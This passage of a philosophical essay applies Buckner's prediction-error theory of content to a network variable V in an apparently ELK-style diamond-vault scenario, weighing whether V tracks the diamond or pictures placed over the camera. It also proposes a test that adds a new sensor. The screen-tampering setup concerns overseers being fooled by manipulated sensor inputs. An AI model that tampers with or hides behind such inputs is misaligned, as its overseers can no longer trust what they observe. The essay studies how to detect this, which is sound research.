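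Buckner's theory suits predictors unusually well because it is built on learning from prediction errors, which a system can detect by comparing its expectations with its next input. He avoids relying on learning in which someone outside the system supplies the right answers, because that person would already be deciding what counts as correct, which a theory of content has to explain. On this view, an inspector's reports are a worse basis for content than the predictor's own errors about frames.

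Suppose V is still high for some pictures of the diamond on temporary screens. When a screen comes down and the pedestal is bare, the network makes an error, and training adjusts V or the variable for the screen. If further training would reliably make V respond to the diamond and not to its picture, then V is already about the diamond, and its high value while the screen is up is a mistake. The reply based on later frames gives the same answer, but this argument depends on whether training on future errors would make V track the diamond better, not on whether the diamond explained the decoder's past successes.

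The theory is less helpful for tampering that no later frame exposes. Buckner uses a model of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, in which a small middle layer summarises a larger input. Learning separates patterns that lead to different outcomes and merges those that lead to the same ones. A diamond and a picture of one on a permanent screen lead to the same frames, so such a network would tend to merge them. Buckner accepts this and declines to attribute contents that go beyond what the system could ever learn to distinguish. V would then not be specifically about diamonds, as opposed to permanent, perfect pictures of them.

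Whether the network can still learn also matters. If the engineers freeze its weights, no prediction error will revise V, and V seems to lose this kind of content for the same reason the frog lacks it. If they leave training on, V would keep it, even though every activation might be the same on the day they decide. Buckner also assigns contents to the representations of whole agents that explore their surroundings, not to components, so applying his theory to V stretches it. He leaves open whether Millikan's consumers could confer forward-looking contents.

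The theory suggests an experiment that an owner could run. Buckner and two colleagues tested whether ravens represent being seen or only another bird's line of gaze. The ravens first learned to watch through a peephole as an experimenter hid food, and then to steal it. Later, they hid food themselves near an open peephole while recorded sounds of another raven played behind it. They behaved as if a rival were watching, although they could see no rival's gaze. They had connected a new cue with being seen, which a bird that represented only lines of gaze would have no reason to do.

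Engineers could install a scale in the vault that the network has never used, continue training on predictions alone, and see whether V starts to respond to the diamond's weight. Dretske's rule about several routes to one state supports the same test. They could then cover the lens with a picture of the diamond and remove the diamond itself. If V goes low because the scale reads zero, while the network still predicts a frame with a diamond in it, V has followed the diamond through a channel that was not part of its earlier training. A critic could still say that V now combines frames with scale readings, but would have to revise that description each time the engineers installed another sensor and V learned to use it.
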